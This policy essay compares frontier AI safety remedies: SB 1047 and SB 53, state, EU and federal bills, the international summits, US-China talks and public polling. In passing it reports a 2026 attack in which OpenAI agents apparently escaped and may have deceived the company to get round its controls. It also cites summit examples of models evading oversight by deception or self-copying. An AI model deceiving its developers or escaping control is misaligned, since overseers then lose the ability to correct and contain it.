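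However, Amodei asked for some things that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from liability. Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in its competition with other large companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. A law that made Google wait too would reduce the disadvantage to Anthropic of being cautious, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

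Developers usually describe a competition problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised their view as a belief that no company could risk slowing down alone. The remedy depends on what a company would gain by cheating. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while one that slows down alone gets 0. If the one that races against a slower rival gets 2, each prefers to slow down once it is sure that the other will, so reliable inspections may be enough. If it gets 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does. This second case is a true prisoner's dilemma, and escaping it takes penalties as well as inspections.

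OpenAI's voluntary standards would suit a race milder than a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei's law would work in either case. The prize for the leading developer is probably large enough that the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, cited by The New Indian Express, models the race between two countries. In that model, the more the winner stands to gain, the fewer the situations in which a rational country would agree to slow down.

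Competition explains the companies' behaviour best, because they took short steps alone and asked for longer ones from everybody. But it is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to stop. Mowshowitz suggests telling the difference by asking Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer and country. Amodei also objects to a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes people can build it safely, and both objections would apply even then. He seems to want developers to build the same technology more slowly, while many campaigners for a pause doubt that anyone should build it.

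### The administration's response

President Trump rejected a slowdown within three days of Amodei's first essay. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", understandably, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

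The administration accepted some of the measures that would make pacing possible. It agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and Trump signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors. Officials had also held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, so they were willing to delay a particular model that alarmed them. But they have not accepted a general limit on speed, and a company can comply with the whole accord and still train its next model as fast as it likes.

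## What did legislatures keep and what did they remove?

Legislatures that passed laws on frontier AI between 2024 and 2026 mostly kept duties to publish, test and report. They usually dropped prior approval, new agencies and powers to halt a model. The comparison is clearest in California, where the legislature passed two frontier AI bills by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

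### How SB 1047 began

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in the California Legislature in February 2024. The introduced version required a developer to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination" before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one likely to perform as well. To make that determination, the developer had to reasonably rule out the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after outsiders had modified it. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

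A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model if it had strong security, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. But it could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

No official had to approve any of this. Developers assessed their own models and submitted a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. The bill put the burden of proof on developers, as Wasil and colleagues wanted, but let them decide whether they had met it.

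In June an Assembly committee brought the bill closer to licensing. The amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model the bill covered. The committee correctly denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", since private auditors would issue the certificates, but an auditor could still have kept a model off the market by refusing one, as a licensing authority can. By August an annual audit had replaced the certificate requirement, and a model didn't have to pass it before release.

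| Provision | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as amended, June 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | The same | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board; an existing agency writes the rules | None |
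| Shutdown ability | Required unless the developer has found the model safe | Required | Required | Not required |
| Liability | For training or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk | For using or releasing one despite an unreasonable risk | The same, but judged by "reasonable care" | No new liability for harm |
| Audit | By third parties "as appropriate" | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual, from 2026 | None; the developer describes its use of outside assessors |
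| Published framework | No; the protocol goes to the Division | No; the protocol goes to the Division | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | The same | 10% of its compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation |

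### Who wanted the changes

Most of the August changes answered complaints from industry. In July Anthropic (2024) had sent the legislature a long list of amendments and offered its support if legislators made all of them. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic said it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying the policy to a product, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong precautions.

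Anthropic wanted developers to design and publish their own protocols. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state would act only against developers that failed to publish a protocol, lied about it or didn't follow it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

Wiener accepted much of this on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, matched several of the changes to the people who had sought them. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division in response to critics of bureaucracy. For those who feared premature enforcement, he limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent danger. He also removed a rule on uniform pricing that start-ups and larger companies had complained about. For open-source developers, he added a permanent exemption for anyone who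 spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model.

Legislators also removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The new standard requires a developer to be as careful as a reasonable person would have been, so a developer can meet it even if its precautions fail.

Wiener didn't accept every requested change. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the annual audits and the identity checks on cloud customers. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but that the company was still concerned about the auditing rules.

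The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued before the August amendments that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave other reasons. He objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public would have a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to take account of where people used a system and to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. He didn't criticise the audits, the shutdown requirement or the new board, but the law he signed a year later omits all three and keeps the 10²⁶ threshold.

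### What SB 53 requires

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the new bill as a narrower, transparency-focused attempt to carry out some recommendations from the academics Newsom had asked for advice after the veto.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models that its own staff use.

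SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. The main thing it leaves out is liability for developers whose poor protocols contribute to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Victims can still sue under existing law, but SB 53 doesn't make it easier for them to win.

A large developer must also comply with its own framework, which makes a voluntary policy legally binding, but the developer still writes the policy. A company that had promised to pause, as Anthropic once did, could drop the promise by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law wouldn't prevent such changes, but competitors and journalists would notice them, which may discourage some.

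For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, a first violation could have cost up to $100 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. However, the larger penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent risk. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty as soon as a large developer fails to publish a required document or breaks a promise in its framework. The smaller penalty is therefore easier to impose, but it is unlikely to worry a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

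The duty to report incidents also became narrower. SB 1047 covered any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, when the report can do little to help stop the thief.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries, would be a difficult case. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, since it covered autonomous model behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 would require one only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that they had not.

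SB 1047 would have let California officials change the compute threshold every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53's revenue test also means that a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing doesn't count as a large developer. It would have to report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it wouldn't need a framework. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory because it used a test of training cost.

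Both bills nominally kept research funding in the form of CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Under SB 53, even the committee that would design the cluster can start work only if the legislature provides the money.

### New York, Illinois and private auditors

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York used it as a blueprint within three months.

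New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with wording based on California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

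New York is stricter than California because it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Legislatures have generally been reluctant to create agencies, and this office is a modest exception because it belongs to an existing department and doesn't approve models before release.

Illinois's SB 315 brings back the independent audit, which California had dropped. It provides for annual audits from 2028, the same starting date as in the June 2024 version of California's SB 1047. The delay gives an auditing profession time to develop. But the Californian version would have made developers wait for a certificate, while an annual audit may come months after a company has released the model.

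Two other California bills dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state choose private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm from their models. Neither bill was law when Newsom signed SB 53.

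SB 813 would have given developers a reason to accept inspection without requiring it. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depend on their fees would have an incentive to be lenient. The state would have to withdraw approval from bad certifiers, which would require some of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

### The European Union's stronger powers

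The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on documents and tests, but the European Commission has much more power to act on them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting incidents, apply only to models with systemic risk.

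The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each covered model. Most leading American developers signed at least that chapter, but Meta refused to sign any of the code. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in some other way.

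The drafters of the code also made concessions. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that the third draft, in March 2025, replaced specific security measures with a general goal and reduced the information companies had to share. The draft also removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the systemic risks that companies always had to assess. Transformer found it clearer about when companies needed outside assessments, so Europe kept third-party testing while California was removing compulsory audits.

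Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its provider to withdraw it from the European market. This last power is the most important exception to the removal of halting powers, though providers can still release a model without the Commission's prior approval.

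### What has been enforced?

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, and it can't yet use them against some of the best-known models, because models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law has applied since January 2026, but outsiders have little information to judge it by. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported in 2025 that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The department said it could carry out its part of the law only with extra money.

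A framework that a company wrote for itself may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. To settle such a case, a court would first have to determine what the company had promised, and vague wording would make that harder.

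Both laws have reached the fourth step of uptake, binding rules. Their effect so far comes from companies that comply without a lawsuit. The documents alone can't show whether the laws have made any model safer.

### Two bills in Congress

Several federal bills include provisions that California removed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill would require audits and assessments depending on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organisations to examine developers' practices and how they respond to risks. Unlike the developers, these organisations would need a licence.

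The FRONTIER Act would back its emergency power to suspend a model with civil or criminal penalties. "It doesn't work on the voluntary system," Trahan told CNN, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN* (2026). The bill combines evaluation with this limited power to halt, and it would add a senior official, whereas California avoided creating a new regulator.

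Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from different parties, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. SB 1047 had required this ability, but SB 53 left it out. Developers can't shut down downloaded copies of an open model, but those that keep their weights private should be able to meet the requirement fairly cheaply.

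Both bills were still at the second step of uptake in early December. WLRN, citing Politico, reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill in September, and that drafts of it would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models. This would bring back the liability missing from SB 53.

Newsom has reconsidered one of these provisions too. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study new AI safety rules, including whether to require a kill switch, Scripps News reports. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required one. The Hugging Face attack made a shutdown requirement easier to defend because the risk was no longer purely hypothetical. So far, legislators have proposed such requirements more often than they have enacted them.

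### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could replace the state rules with stricter ones, weaker ones or none at all. In March 2025 Google and OpenAI asked the Trump administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, according to Transformer. Google wanted a unified national framework but said little about what it should contain. OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government on security risks.

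That summer, Congress came close to preempting state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. If the moratorium had survived, California could hardly have enforced a law like SB 53.

Policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht then suggested that safety advocates accept broad preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. They feared that advocates would have less influence later, when worries about children and jobs dominated the debate. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim replied that a broad deal would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. He argued that Democrats would demand exceptions to preemption, and that each exception would lose Republican votes. He added that abandoning allies who cared about other harms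 would make future coalitions harder to build.

Hashim preferred a narrower exchange. Congress would require transparency, give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and perhaps introduce testing. In return, it would preempt state laws on those subjects only. Developers might have much the same duties as under SB 53, but with a single set of rules. The states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved inadequate, which is a real drawback because the federal government has moved more slowly than they have.

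In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, if it finds the federal rule at least as strict. The law overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, can't add its own.

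### What the 2026 elections changed

The Democratic victories in November have not yet changed any AI law. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both bills have support in both parties, which should help because Democratic leaders can schedule votes but will still need some Republicans to pass most bills in the Senate.

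Preemption without federal safety rules now looks less likely, since Democrats will decide what reaches the floor of each chamber. A bill that combines preemption with such rules has better prospects, but Democrats couldn't override a Trump veto alone. An override requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

California also elected a new governor because term limits barred Newsom from running again. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide whether to act on the kill switch study.

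## Which remedies did the international summits adopt?

National laws have limited effect on developers abroad, so governments have also discussed frontier AI at four summits, in Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). At the first two, they adopted evaluations and shared scientific research. They never agreed to licensing, compute thresholds or a pause, and by New Delhi they had also dropped testing for dangerous abilities from their agreements.

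| Text | Who signed | What it endorses | What it omits or softens | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Safety testing, shared science, public research | No licence, threshold or halt | No; signatories "resolve" to cooperate |
| Bletchley testing statement | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China | Tests before and after release | No duty to act on the results | No; governments "plan" to invest |
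| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU; then 27 and the EU, but not China | A network of institutes, thresholds for severe risk | Leaves the thresholds for later | No; ministers state a "shared intent" |
| Seoul company commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks, and no model whose risks stay too high | Companies set their own thresholds | No; the commitments are "voluntary" |
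| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the US or UK | Access, open models, jobs, clean energy | Only "notes" the earlier commitments | No |
| New Delhi declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK and China | Access, adoption, skills | Frontier risks | No; its schemes are "voluntary" |

### Tests, science and institutes at Bletchley

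*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories shared many of the concerns behind the call for a pause, but they called for mild remedies: better tools for safety testing, more openness from developers about dangerous abilities, and more public research. Each country could still choose its own rules.

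The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says participants also discussed stricter ideas, including presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until proven safe. The model would have to pass "gates" before release, a requirement close to a licence. Several participants also expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Participants left these ideas for later summits, but the governments' texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi contain no such gate.

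Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. Under the terms in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would ensure, in line with its own laws, that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its country. Governments would share the results where they could do so safely.

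The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, advised by a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The report summarises evidence but doesn't recommend policies, so a government can endorse it without accepting any particular remedy. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), can still be awkward for companies because it cites research on whether developers keep their voluntary promises.

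### What the companies promised at Seoul

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists their examples, such as a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China didn't sign at Seoul, though it had signed at Bletchley and would sign in Paris.

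Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further than any government. They made eight commitments, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

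No other summit text came as close to adopting a halt. In effect, the companies had accepted a weaker version of the Bletchley check, in which the developer sets the standard, judges the evidence and decides whether its own model passes.

An introductory sentence weakens the promise further by letting the companies' approaches to all eight commitments "evolve" with the science, provided they explain the change publicly. The promise to stop is part of the fourth commitment, so a company could arguably dilute it and still claim to have complied. Anthropic came close to doing so in February 2026, when it revised its policy so that it could continue in a close race with careless competitors. The revision is hard to reconcile with its promise at Seoul, though Anthropic did explain its reasons publicly.

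### How far they kept the promise

The easiest part of the promise to check is whether each company published a framework. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that the Midas Project found, just after the Paris deadline, that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Four more companies had joined by then or would soon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, still had no adequate framework as of November 2025.

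Some of the other companies that had not kept their commitments were large or well known. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, among the companies that had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks of varying quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers say the low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

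This vagueness makes the promise to stop almost impossible to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders examine whether companies follow their own policies, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had agreed to commission such reviews. A reviewer could catch a company breaking a clear rule but would find it much harder to judge whether the company had broken a vague one.

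### A change of subject at Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, is mainly about access to AI in poorer countries, open models, jobs and energy use. Its short passage on safety praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks it mentions are those to "information integrity". The statement mentions computing power, which the US and the EU had used to decide which models to regulate, only as a resource for public-interest projects.

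The United States and Britain, which had founded the first safety institutes, refused to sign, as Business Standard (2025) reported. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

Both signed a year later in New Delhi, along with China and Russia. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's text of the declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its section on secure and trusted AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but does not call for tests for dangerous abilities. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported the outcome together with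 a "$200 billion boost".

The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 in New Delhi, while the texts' demands on developers weakened. This was probably partly because the hosts wanted more signatures, but they also wanted to discuss other subjects. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" to include development and practical uses. Most of the 87 countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and the shortage of computers and trained people is a more immediate problem for them. As a result of the change, the summits no longer gave governments an occasion to finish the work on thresholds they had begun at Seoul.

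A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

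The institutes kept testing frontier models for the most dangerous abilities after both governments renamed them, although the new names suggest a retreat from the Bletchley agenda. The renaming may even have protected that work, since a government that dislikes "AI safety" can still want to know whether a model can break into its computers.

### The Security Council and the talks with China

Catastrophic risk returned to the international agenda in 2026, outside the summit series. The UN Security Council had first met about AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue and Bengio. By then Bengio co-chaired a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had created in 2025.

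dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested countries make narrow agreements that all of them support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested that they build evaluation systems that keep up with the technology and agree on common testing standards. Delangue asked for stronger standards on disclosing incidents but warned against making policy out of fear. He thought the biggest danger was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI.

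Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio went further, urging governments to establish binding international rules and not to believe companies that say they are trapped in a race, because the race is "the product of choices". Council members disagreed about how to respond. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

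Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. That difference matters little, but neither version defines an incident, so each side could decide for itself whether, for example, an attack by escaped agents was worth reporting.

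In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement would extend a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from Shenzhen includes the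 new agreement. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI and would not restrict what developers train.

The talks have not reduced the competition between the two countries. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

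### Why governments agree on tests and not on caps

If every signatory has to agree to a text, it can go no further than the least willing of them will accept. Testing doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results, and it is useful even to a country that does it alone. Shared science has the same advantages.

A cap on training is only worth accepting if rivals obey it too. Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley, would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a cap, while the United States and China would give up a great deal. Those two countries therefore have the strongest reasons to refuse, even though their consent matters most.

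However, a cap would at first need the consent of only the few countries that have frontier developers or make advanced chips, not of 87 countries. The dialogue between the United States and China is therefore a more promising place to negotiate one than another large summit, if either government ever wants to.

Governments can conclude binding treaties on AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened one for signature that covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it makes broad exceptions for national security and sets no limit on frontier models. A treaty that limited them would have to define what it forbids precisely enough for inspectors to check. The campaigners' draft treaties mostly do this with a compute threshold. Such a treaty would also have to give inspectors access to data centres and specify what happens to countries that cheat or never join.

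Each signatory would also need the power to control its own companies. An American president who promised other countries a cap would probably need a new law to impose it at home, and the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. International agreement therefore depends on the same domestic politics that removed the strictest provisions from SB 1047.

The 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first, a rule meant to keep any important country from staying out. Yet every nuclear power except North Korea had stopped testing by the end of the 1990s. Countries can evidently hold back without a binding treaty when they can see that others are doing the same. No existing instrument can detect an AI training run from abroad the way seismometers can detect an underground explosion from another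 continent.

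## Do public support and radical demands help a remedy?

A government can keep a promise to limit AI only if its voters and legislators will accept the limit. Campaigners for strict rules often say the public is on their side, and polls mostly support this claim. Since 2023, majorities of Americans and Britons have told pollsters they want AI regulated. In some polls, majorities have backed a pause or a ban on superintelligence, but neither country has enacted either measure.

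### What the polls asked

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, surveyed Americans in April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter for a six-month pause. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on AI research. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour with other wordings, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Rethink Priorities also found that 70% wanted the government to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Companies need FDA approval before they can sell a drug, so this comes close to a question about licensing, although some respondents may only have liked the idea of a regulator.

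In June 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed people about that spring's statement on extinction risk from AI. Support was higher, at 58%, but this figure does not measure support for a pause, because the statement proposes no remedy.

Campaign groups and think tanks paid for most of the later polls in the table. YouGov polled for ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, and Gallup polled for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with competition against China. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey in 2025 and published it around the time it called for a ban.

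| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | A pause on AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | The same | Regulation like the FDA's | 70% for, 21% against |
| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,407 US adults | The statement on extinction risk | 58% for, 22% against |
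| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | Making developers prove safety before release | 87% for |
| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | The same | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% for |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup for the think tank | 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | Whether developers should build superhuman AI | 64% want none until it is proven safe, or none ever |

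The 64% in the last row combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once somebody had shown it was safe and controllable. It therefore fits the institute's own demand, a prohibition that scientists and the public could lift, better than it fits the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The British poll is similarly ambiguous. Far more people wanted developers to prove their systems safe than wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI. But a strict requirement for proof could amount to a ban, though respondents presumably imagined one that a careful company could meet.

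Gallup's question is more informative than most because it mentioned a drawback, slower development. About seven in ten respondents also wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, likewise reports that the public "overwhelmingly favours more active regulation" and that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote.

### Why support may not win votes

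Poll respondents give up nothing by answering a question on a subject the pollster chose, whereas voters in an election have to weigh AI against every other issue. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters support a ban on superintelligence and 30 oppose it. If only two of the supporters and four of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the ban gains two votes and loses four, even though supporters outnumber opponents two to one.

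Rethink Priorities found signs of such weak commitment in its first survey. About 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Wilson observes that at least as many people should then worry a lot about AI, but 72% said they worried about it little or not at all in daily life.

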